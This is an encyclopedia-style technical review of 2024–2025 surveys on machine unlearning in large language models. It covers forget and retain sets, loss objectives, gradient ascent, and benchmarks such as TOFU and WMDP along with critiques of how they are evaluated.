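# Surveys of large language model unlearning from 2024 and 2025

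## What language model unlearning is and which surveys review it

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the unwanted material may be someone's address, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The idea grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but erasing a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Researchers later applied the same techniques to copyrighted and dangerous material. At least eight groups published reviews of this work between February 2024 and October 2025. The reviews classify the methods differently, partly because researchers have never agreed on what unlearning has to achieve.

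### Why developers do not simply retrain

One way to unlearn is to delete the offending documents and retrain the model on the rest. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that researchers often treat this as the gold standard, but that it is rarely an option for a language model because training takes too long and costs too much.

Retraining is expensive, and it also requires the whole original dataset, which many companies responsible for a model have never had. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firm that builds a service on Llama 2, which Meta released for others to adapt. The firm cannot see Meta's pretraining data, yet the law may still oblige it to honour an erasure request, and the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". Requests also keep arriving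 after a model goes into use, as *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out, so retraining once would not be enough. Somebody also has to work out which documents to delete, which Liu and colleagues consider hard and sometimes infeasible.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains one model on each, adding the shard's data slice by slice and saving a copy of the model after every slice. The finished system combines the models' predictions. To erase a document, the developer deletes it from its slice and retrains that shard's model from the last copy saved before that slice, so the document has no influence on the result. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues judge SISA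 impractical for language models because storing the copies and running many models at once takes so much memory and computing. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each request but makes the combined system less capable. SISA also can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way, which Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, regard as a serious constraint on its use.

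Most unlearning research therefore starts with the trained model and tries to change the model or its inputs and outputs.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

The classical definition of unlearning divides a training set $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, which holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, which holds the rest. The retrained model is the one the developer would get by training from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model matches the retrained model. Utility is how well the unlearned model still performs on everything outside the unlearning request.

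Matching needs some care, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give two different models. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over models. Write $A(D)$ for the model that a training algorithm $A$ produces from $D$, $F(D_f, A(D))$ for that model after a forgetting algorithm $F$ has altered it, and $P$ for the distribution over possible outcomes. Exact forgetting requires

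$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(F(D_f, A(D))),\; P(A(D \setminus D_f))\big) = 0,$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions. Approximate forgetting lets the distance rise as far as a threshold $t$ that the developer finds acceptable. Retraining meets the exact standard by construction. Most published methods come with no proof that they meet either one, and their inventors rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

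For language models the two sets have drifted away from these definitions. Liu and colleagues accept a forget set that researchers have written themselves, or have extracted from the model by prompting it, since the target is more often a general concept than a list of documents. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, go further and define the forget set by what comes out of the model:

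$$D_f = \{(x, y_f) \mid \forall x\}.$$

Here $y_f$ is an undesired output and $x$ is any prompt that produces it. The paper's example is a model trained on bank data. It should not reveal a customer's income, whether a user asks about that customer by name or asks for the income of any person it has data on.

Zheyuan Liu and colleagues derive three scores between 0 and 1 from this definition. Accuracy is the share of undesired outputs in the training data that the altered model no longer produces under any prompt. Generalizability is the same share for undesired outputs that the training data did not contain. Locality is the share of retain-set prompts on which the altered model answers exactly as the original did, whether or not the original was right. None of the scores compares the altered model with the retrained model. No finite test can establish accuracy or generalizability as defined,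 because both cover every possible prompt, so in practice evaluators test a sample of prompts, which may not be hard enough.

### The objective that most methods share

Without a retrained model to aim at, most methods adjust the weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) so as to minimise a substitute quantity. Liu and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big].$$

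Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The loss $\ell(y \mid x;\theta)$ gets smaller as the model assigns $y$ a higher probability given $x$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set written beneath it. In this formula $y_f$ is the response the developer wants after unlearning, such as "I don't know" (Zheyuan Liu's group uses the same symbol for the undesired output). The first term is the forget loss and the second is the retain loss. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts. A large value protects utility, and a developer with no retain set uses zero.

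Li and colleagues write what looks like the opposite:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\{-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\}.$$

The minus sign is there because their forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ measures the model's error on the original forget-set answers, and the developer wants to increase that error. For example, one question in TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi, and the original answer is "Hina Ameen". With the first formula, a developer can train the model to answer "I don't know". With the second, the developer trains it away from "Hina Ameen" without specifying what it should say instead. Liu and colleagues show a reply from Zephyr-7B-beta after the second kind of unlearning. It says that the author's name "is not mentioned" and then ends with the stray word "sierpina".

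If the loss is the usual negative log-probability, the first formula cannot fall below zero, so training can level off. In the second, $-\mathcal{L}_f$ falls without limit as the probability of the old answer approaches zero. Only the retain term or stopping training early keeps the model from degrading until it produces nonsense.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, covers both versions with one template, $\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega(\vartheta,\theta)$. The forget loss $L_f$ differs between methods, and the optional third term penalises new weights $\vartheta$ that are far from the original weights $\theta$. A low total means that the model behaves as the developer wished on the examples in the two sets, but it may still differ from a model that never saw the data.

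### Knowledge from fine-tuning and knowledge from pretraining

How far researchers can check that resemblance depends on whether the model learned the knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage on general text, or during fine-tuning, a shorter second stage on a chosen dataset. Li and colleagues distinguish two experimental designs on this basis.

In the first, which they call fine-tuning-then-unlearning, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a small, often synthetic dataset already divided into a forget set and a retain set, then try to remove the forget set's influence. The researchers know exactly which examples taught the model the target facts. They can also easily produce the retrained model, since they need only repeat the fine-tuning on the retain set. Liu and colleagues give this ease of retraining as the reason for using fictitious data.

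The second design, direct unlearning, tries to remove knowledge that a model learned in pretraining, usually from many scattered sources. When Eldan and Russinovich tried in 2023 to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter, they wanted the model to stop producing such content whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. In this design, the forget set is only a sample of the relevant text, which nobody has fully located, and there is no retrained model to compare with. Hazardous knowledge normally comes from scattered pretraining text too. Success in the first design is therefore weak evidence about direct unlearning, the design that matters for most safety uses.

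Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that much of this second kind of work should not be called "unlearning". They would reserve the word for cases with a precisely specified forget set and a result at least approximately indistinguishable from retraining. They argue that many requests are about policy. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, because no dataset can settle that.

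Their other argument concerns abilities that a model learns from its data. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. The model will pass a simple test if it declines to answer the questions in that dataset. But if it still solves a broad range of hard problems because it was trained on the traces, they still influence it. Comparing it with a model retrained without the traces would settle the question, because it may keep the ability only if the retrained model has it too.

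Qiu and colleagues start from the same ideal but adopt a different working rule. They conclude that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference, because full retraining is generally infeasible for a language model and outside auditors cannot see proprietary training data. They instead require that the model no longer memorise the forget set's content while it preserves everything else. A large commercial model can at least be tested against this rule, whereas a strict comparison with retraining is usually not possible. As Yoon and colleagues point out, however, a model that has merely learned to refuse may pass, depending on how the evaluator measures memorisation. Xu and colleagues take an intermediate position. They accept requests that point to no particular training data, provided that the requester states an explicit target and a reference for judging the result, and they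 do not count refusal alone as removal.

### The methods under review

Most methods in the surveys fall into four groups. Gradient ascent reverses training to make the forget set less likely under the model. Preference-style methods, chiefly negative preference optimization (NPO), treat forget-set answers as dispreferred responses and compare the model with the original. Representation misdirection, whose standard method is RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless direction. RMU and related methods change only part of the network. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt, its embedding (the numerical form the network receives) or the output.

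### The surveys of 2024 and 2025

Three reviews remain. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is one of the earliest surveys of language model unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (Xu, 2024) also covers older kinds of model. In a June 2025 survey, Ren and colleagues examine what each method is meant to do to the knowledge it targets.

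| Survey | First posting and publication | Papers covered | Organising idea | Experiments of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yao and colleagues | February 2024; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, February 2025 | Not stated | Changes to the model against changes to the input | None listed; prints sample outputs |
| Qu and colleagues | March 2024 | Not stated | Structured against unstructured data | Re-tested one public model |
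| Yi Xu | April 2024 | Not stated | Whether the method tunes the weights | None listed |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | April 2024; *Artificial Intelligence Review*, 2025 | Not stated | Where in the model the change happens | None listed |
| Zheyuan Liu and colleagues | July 2024 | Not stated | Optimising weights against unlearning in the prompt, for text and image models | One chart scoring four methods |
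| Li, Geng and colleagues | February 2025; revised May 2025 | Not stated; counts ten types of method | Technique, with a rating for each type | None, as the authors state |
| Ren and colleagues | June 2025 | Not stated | Intention: to remove knowledge or to suppress it | None listed |
| Qiu and colleagues | October 2025 | Over 180 | When the method acts: during training, after it or in use | None listed |

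"None listed" means the authors name no experiments among their contributions. The preprint server lists the survey by Li, Geng and colleagues under another name, with the first two authors in the opposite order: Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models*.

The surveys report few experiments of their own. Qu and colleagues evaluated a single model, the public version of Llama 2 from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. Zheyuan Liu and colleagues compared four methods for removing harmful responses from LLaMA2-7B, including SKU, which they developed themselves, and scored each on safety and on a general knowledge test. Li and colleagues say in their limitations section that they cannot offer empirical validation without original experiments. The surveys' conclusions about methods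 therefore depend mostly on results that other people obtained on different models with different tests.

### How each survey made its case

The early surveys claimed to fill a gap. Liu and colleagues called theirs, to the best of their knowledge, the first comprehensive and in-depth review. They described two 2023 papers, by Si and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, as preliminary, and said that Zhang's group had dealt mainly with privacy, while they would also cover the removal of unwanted abilities. Qu and colleagues found that an earlier paper on the right to be forgotten had no dedicated taxonomy and no evaluation. Yi Xu saw a lack of comprehensive surveys that covered language models. These three surveys appeared within about three months of one another, so their claims to fill a gap are weak evidence about which other surveys were already in preparation.

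Some later surveys include a table comparing them with earlier ones. Zheyuan Liu and colleagues compared their survey with six others and marked their own as meeting every criterion. They marked none of the six as covering generalizability or models that handle both text and images.

Li and colleagues include a table comparing their survey with four earlier ones, by Si's group, Yi Xu and two groups each led by a Liu. By their count, the earlier surveys cover three, three, six and five types of method, and the new one covers ten. They also count adversarial evaluations, which are attempts to recover the forgotten material by, for example, rephrasing a question or training the model a little more. They find five in the survey by Sijia Liu's group, none in the other three and seven in their own. From this comparison they conclude that earlier surveys were out of date, and that each either lacked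 a systematic taxonomy or dealt only with text. They even claim that no comprehensive survey had systematically organised the work on unlearning.

The count of adversarial evaluations reflects a real difference, because whether forgetting survives an attack became a central question. The larger claim is hard to accept. The table and the reference list both omit Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, who had published a detailed taxonomy a year earlier. The table also marks Zheyuan Liu and colleagues as having no taxonomy, although they divide the methods into two categories, each with subdivisions. It dates the survey by Sijia Liu's group to June 2024, four months after it was first posted.

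Qiu and colleagues write that most earlier surveys were too broad, concentrated on one specialised aspect or missed the extensive research published after October 2024. The last criticism is plausible in such a young field, and their review of more than 180 papers published since 2021 partly addresses that gap. They say their survey differs from the most recent ones in its new taxonomy and deeper analysis. The taxonomy separates how a method changes the weights from which weights it changes, two questions that earlier schemes had combined.

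In January 2026, Lizzo and Heck's *Unlearning in LLMs* proposed another grouping of unlearning strategies, into data-centric, parameter-centric, architecture-centric, hybrid and other. In September, Xu and colleagues compared six earlier reviews of language model unlearning, including those by Sijia Liu's group, Blanco-Justicia, Geng, Ren and Qiu. They found that all six had paid little attention to coordinating deletion from a model's weights with deletion from the other places where a system keeps information. Language models now often work inside larger systems that look up documents, keep memories of past conversations and pass information to one another, and a fact that a developer has removed from the weights can come back from any of these sources.

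## The benchmarks and measures behind the surveys' judgements

The studies that the surveys rely on often used one of a few benchmarks, which are published sets of texts and test questions that let different groups compare results. Qiu and colleagues describe 18 benchmarks made for unlearning and list the papers that have used each one. They list no papers for eight of the benchmarks and 31 for TOFU, the most popular. The table shows TOFU and four other benchmarks that the surveys describe.

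| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Do researchers train the knowledge in first? | Main test of forgetting | Papers listed by Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Yes | Comparison with a retrained model, using the truth ratio | 31 |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | No | Accuracy on four-choice questions | 17 |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter novels | Yes | Word-for-word recall, answers to questions and signs of past training | 10 |
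| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | Sources disagree | Answers graded by GPT-4 | 9 |
| RWKU | 200 real celebrities | No | Fill-in-the-blank and short-answer questions | 3 |

The 70 entries come from 48 papers, only seven of which used both TOFU and WMDP. Most methods therefore have a score for forgetting invented authors (TOFU) or hazardous science (WMDP), but not both. A survey that ranks all the methods together has to compare results from different tasks.

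In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar concentration in a public list of 72 unlearning papers from 2024. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the papers.

The models are also small. Qiu and colleagues report that experiments have mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights). The WMDP paper is an exception, since it included a model with 34 billion. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, both below 10 billion, for its WMDP tests.

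### TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, based their Task of Fictitious Unlearning on invented authors, so that the researchers would know exactly where a model had learned about these people. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. In a trial run with 50 authors, GPT-4 also chose the biographical details. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles kept using words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model might get details like these right without seeing the data. For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

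They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 questions and answers. They checked that the models had learned the answers by measuring ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that a model reproduces in the right order. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98 and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87. The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 questions.

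Three other sets of questions measure side effects, covering the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. For each set, Maini and colleagues compute three scores (ROUGE, the probability of the right answer and a version of the truth ratio). They combine the nine results into one figure for utility with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is very low, even if the others are good. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of only 0.08.

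### The truth ratio and forget quality

Forgetting is harder to score, because a model may stop giving the expected sentence and still find the true fact more likely than a false one. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to detect this:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $q$ is a question, $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the correct answer and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five wrong answers in the same format. $P$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponents correct for length, because long sentences are less probable than short ones whatever their content. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw. In the paper's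 example, the reworded answer gives Carmen Montenegro's main genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives it as romance.

Suppose the wrong answers average 0.06 after the length correction and the right answer scores 0.6. The truth ratio is 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1. The model scores the right answer ten times as high as the average wrong one, so the fact is still in the model. If unlearning lowers the right answer's score to 0.06 as well, the ratio rises to 1 and the model no longer favors the right answer. If unlearning lowers the score further, to 0.006, the ratio is 10. The model now scores the right answer at a tenth of the average wrong one, which a model never trained on text about the author would not be expected to do.

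Li, Geng and colleagues misinterpret the truth ratio. Their survey gives the same formula, with the wrong answers in the numerator, but states that a lower ratio means better forgetting. On the forget set, a low ratio means that the model still favours the correct answer, and Maini and colleagues label a higher ratio as better there. The survey also contradicts itself, because it then uses $\max(0, 1-R_{\text{truth}})$ to measure how much knowledge a model has kept on the retain set, and that score is high when the ratio is low. Li, Geng and colleagues computed no ratios themselves, so the mistake didn't affect their results, but a reader who relied on it would rank methods in reverse order.

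"Higher is better" is only a rough guide, because the goal is to match the retrained model. Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned and retrained models, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the ratio value at which the share of questions falling below it differs most between the models. It then calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this probability, the p-value, "forget quality". A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

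A test can miss a real difference between two models, and with few questions it can miss a large one. By the formula in the TOFU paper's appendix, two models tested on 400 questions can differ by about 0.10 at the widest point and still pass at the 0.05 level. On 40 questions they can differ by about 0.30. The smallest TOFU task is therefore the easiest to pass in this respect. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried passed even that one, but within five months *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on it, out of a possible 1.

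Forget quality also means little without the utility score. Maini and colleagues point out that a model that produces gibberish may pass the forget quality test because it gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities.

### WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure knowledge that could help someone attack people or computer systems. The benchmark has no invented facts and no retrained model. To avoid publishing a manual for such attacks, its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Academics and consultants wrote the 3,668 multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. *TULIP* (2026) gives the breakdown as 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity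 and 408 on chemistry.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues tested whether such questions are a good substitute for the truly dangerous ones, using 122 biosecurity questions they had removed from the public set because the content was too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions for biology, though the check covered only one unlearning method.

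WMDP tests direct unlearning, so researchers start with a public model and do not train the hazardous knowledge into it. The forget set contains biology papers from PubMed and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. It excludes the test questions because a useful method should generalise from a sample of dangerous text to the whole subject. Nathaniel Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity. They used the chemistry questions only for measurement because they were unsure that removing chemical knowledge would be worth the loss of general ability.

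A method succeeds if accuracy falls towards 25%, the score from guessing among four options, while the model keeps its results on tests such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. But a model retrained without the hazardous papers might score above 25%, because it could still use ordinary biology to rule out some wrong options. Pushing accuracy down to 25% could therefore remove knowledge that didn't come from the forget set. In the original experiments, accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell a long way, and Nathaniel Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method had unlearned too much.

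### Books, news and real people

Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 paper, *Who's Harry Potter?*, describes an experiment that became a benchmark of the same name. According to Li, Geng and colleagues, its forget set combines 2.1 million tokens from the novels with a million tokens of synthetic text. Evaluators ask the model 300 questions about the books, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 5. Evaluators also use standard tests of common sense and question answering to check whether the model has kept its other abilities.

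Qiu's group and Li, Geng and colleagues place this benchmark among those in which researchers first fine-tune the knowledge into the model. Thaker and colleagues say the target text may or may not be in the training data. The description by Thaker and colleagues fits the original experiment better, because Eldan and Russinovich started from the public Llama 2, which already contained knowledge of the stories. They did fine-tune a model on the books, but as a step in their removal method, which may explain the confusion.

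*MUSE* (2024), by Shi, Lee and colleagues, uses the same novels and a collection of news articles. In the books half, the retain set comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki. A method that wiped out everything about Harry Potter would therefore fail. MUSE has six criteria:

- The model should not continue a forget-set passage word for word when given its opening.
- It should not be able to answer questions about the content.
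- An attacker should not be able to tell that the text was once in the training data.
- Performance on other material should hold up.
- The method should cope with larger forget sets.
- It should cope with one request after another.

The third criterion uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's probabilities whether the model was trained on a given text. MUSE's privacy score compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained one, and a score of zero is ideal. Forgetting too much can also lead to a bad score. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) explains that a text that has become far too improbable can reveal that somebody tried to remove it. When Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters, most of the methods reduced recall of the text and its facts to some degree, but only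 one avoided severe privacy leakage, which tests of recall alone would not have detected.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such attacks. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from the attack used in MUSE can vary widely between random samples of data. Qiu and colleagues consider membership inference generally unsuitable for language models because it usually requires training many extra models for comparison. Thaker and colleagues recommend it anyway, arguing that it becomes practical if researchers concentrate on knowledge added by fine-tuning. Li, Geng and colleagues' table of benchmarks omits MUSE, which appeared ten months before their revised survey.

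RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning), which Jin and colleagues released in 2024, gives researchers the names of 200 famous people but no forget set, so they have to generate or find the text themselves. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about these people and 11,379 about neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep, including rephrased questions and questions designed to trick the model. According to Thaker and colleagues, the methods in the original paper could not do well on both groups of questions at once. They suggest that this may be partly due to the benchmark's design, which treats facts about a person as neatly separable from facts about that person's surroundings.

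### Fine-tuned knowledge and convenient retain sets

TOFU's invented facts may be unusually easy to remove. The model learns them in one short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning, and each comes from one small set of sentences, whereas pretrained knowledge usually has many sources. Maini and colleagues list the restriction to fine-tuned knowledge among their limitations, but they did not test whether it makes forgetting easier. Fine-tuning could even make forgetting harder. A ROUGE score of 0.98 means that the model recites the answers almost word for word, and a model would rarely memorize facts this closely about a person who appears on a single web page.

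Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with private individuals in mind, because they expect erasure requests to come mainly from people who appear in a few documents, rather than from presidents or pop stars. TOFU is a reasonable model of such a request. Thaker and colleagues, despite their criticisms, want more benchmarks that use fine-tuned knowledge, because retraining is possible in that setting.

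TOFU's retain set is also convenient. GPT-4 wrote the forget and retain questions from the same template, and a method may train on the same retain questions later used to measure its side effects. Maini and colleagues admit that real-world developers will struggle to find one as suitable. A good retain score on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method would protect knowledge that nobody thought to include in the retain set.

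Thaker and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. Although the two sets may look alike, each question concerns either something to forget or something to keep, never both, so a method can do well by learning to sort the questions. To test this, they joined pairs of TOFU questions. One pair asks for the names of two authors, one born in Astana in 1952, who is in the forget set, and one born in Accra in 1953, who is in the retain set. The retrained model correctly named the second author but failed to name the first. A model trained to answer "I don't know" refused the whole request. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden prompts, answered both parts.

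Across all pairs, both methods did much worse on the retain questions than when those questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent's score hardly changed, although it was lower to begin with. A benchmark's ranking of methods can therefore depend on whether questions are asked one at a time.

They made an even smaller change to the MMLU questions that WMDP uses to measure general ability, replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the forget set. The right answer was still there, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better than before. After unlearning with RMU, the method published with WMDP, the model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU. The experiment covers one model and two versions of one method, but it produced the failure without an attack, and an ordinary question that mentions the virus could do the same.

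### Fitting the method to the test

A fixed set of public questions also makes shortcuts easier. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and substitutes a refusal if it finds one. The filter removed nothing from the model, but it caught every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, and it left all the retain answers unchanged.

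The filter would not satisfy TOFU's own definition of success, because a fixed refusal doesn't resemble a retrained model's answer and the filter leaves the truth ratio undefined. The result is mainly a warning about papers that use TOFU's questions without its statistical test. There may be many of these, since Qiu and colleagues list only 17 of their 31 TOFU papers as reporting the truth ratio.

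On WMDP, the classifier in the first version of the ECO paper had accidentally learned to use the word "college" as a shortcut. The testing software puts a line naming the subject above every question, and many of the harmless subjects have that word in their names. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

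Researchers can also fit a method to the test by choosing when to stop training. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports each method's results from the point in training where its forget quality was highest. This treats the methods equally, but a developer without a retrained model cannot calculate forget quality and so would not know when to stop.

### What a single answer misses

The most common measure in Qiu and colleagues' survey is ROUGE, which 47 papers used. Evaluators usually apply it to one answer per question, and in TOFU the model generates that answer by picking the most probable token at each step. Maini and colleagues warn that this can create an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's top answer becomes wrong while the true answer stays as probable as before.

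Chat systems often pick their words partly at random, so any remaining probability of the true answer matters. If a model gives the true answer one time in ten, a test that takes only its most probable answer may never show it, but someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Qiu's group describes a proposal by Scholten and colleagues to score a model on many sampled answers instead of one. The truth ratio also helps, because it uses probabilities directly.

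A question's format can similarly hide knowledge. Thaker and colleagues cite work by Lynch and colleagues on the Harry Potter model, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained on sentence completion. The model still answered multiple-choice questions accurately.

The benchmarks' creators had acknowledged some of these limits from the start. The WMDP paper warned that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", and Maini and colleagues listed kinds of unlearning that TOFU does not cover. Thaker and colleagues found that many researchers ignored such warnings, and that several papers had tested unlearning only on WMDP. They asked for hidden test questions in several formats, and for each paper to state what kind of user or attacker its method should withstand.

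Even so, researchers have kept using the old benchmarks. At the end of 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU "the de facto testbed" for the field. In August 2026, *GROM* (2026) reported results on MUSE, and a month later *TULIP* used both TOFU and WMDP.

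## Gradient ascent, and whether it removes knowledge

Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, is the simplest method in the surveys, and many later methods began as attempts to fix its problems. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) concluded that gradient ascent hides knowledge in practice, though reversing the training seems a natural way to remove it.

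### Training in reverse

A language model learns by predicting the next token. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the actual next token after reading the tokens before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the other way, and gradient ascent flips the sign:

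$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \qquad\quad \text{ascent: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Raising the loss on the forget set lowers the log-probability of its text, and a log-probability has no lower limit.

| Probability $p$ of the old answer | Log-probability | Push on the answer's score, $1-p$ |
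|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 |
| One in a million | −13.8 | 0.999999 |
| One in a trillion | −27.6 | Almost exactly 1 |

The network gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The last column is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the old answer's score, which determines how strongly a gradient ascent step lowers that score. In ordinary training, the same quantity determines how strongly a step raises the score, and it shrinks as the model learns, falling to 0.01 when the answer's probability reaches 0.99. In gradient ascent, it is close to its maximum when the answer's probability is already near zero.

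A user could not tell whether an answer has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing. But lowering the probability from the first to the second raises the loss as much as lowering it from certainty to one in a million. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the weights for no practical benefit, and the model needs those same weights for everything else it does.

### The founding experiment

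Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought the idea from classification models to language models. They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Each forget set contained 32 passages of 200 tokens, drawn at random from a published list of 15,000 that are fairly easy to extract from such models. They averaged their results over five draws.

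Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so they set one using two measures of memorisation. For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the beginning of a passage, let it continue, and measured the share of ten-token runs in its output that also appeared in the rest of the real passage. They averaged this share over beginnings of different lengths. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top guess is the actual next token. They stopped the ascent when both measures fell below their averages for 10,000 passages the model had never seen.

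| GPT-Neo size (parameters) | Extraction likelihood, % | Memorization accuracy, % | Average accuracy on nine tests, % | Dialogue score | Passes through the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

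All 32 passages went into one batch, so each pass was a single update of the weights. The largest model needed about eleven updates and lost almost no performance. Jang and colleagues estimated that unlearning took 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. They concluded that larger models are better at unlearning, though they compared only three sizes of one model family.

The damage from unlearning depended heavily on how many passages were forgotten at once and what they contained. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, while forgetting the same 128 in four successive groups of 32 did almost no harm. In a separate test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, forgetting eight passages of Enron emails lowered the average test score by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight passages from patent backgrounds lowered it by 4.5. Jang and colleagues suggested that highly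 patterned text, such as lists of emails or code, is safer to forget than ordinary prose.

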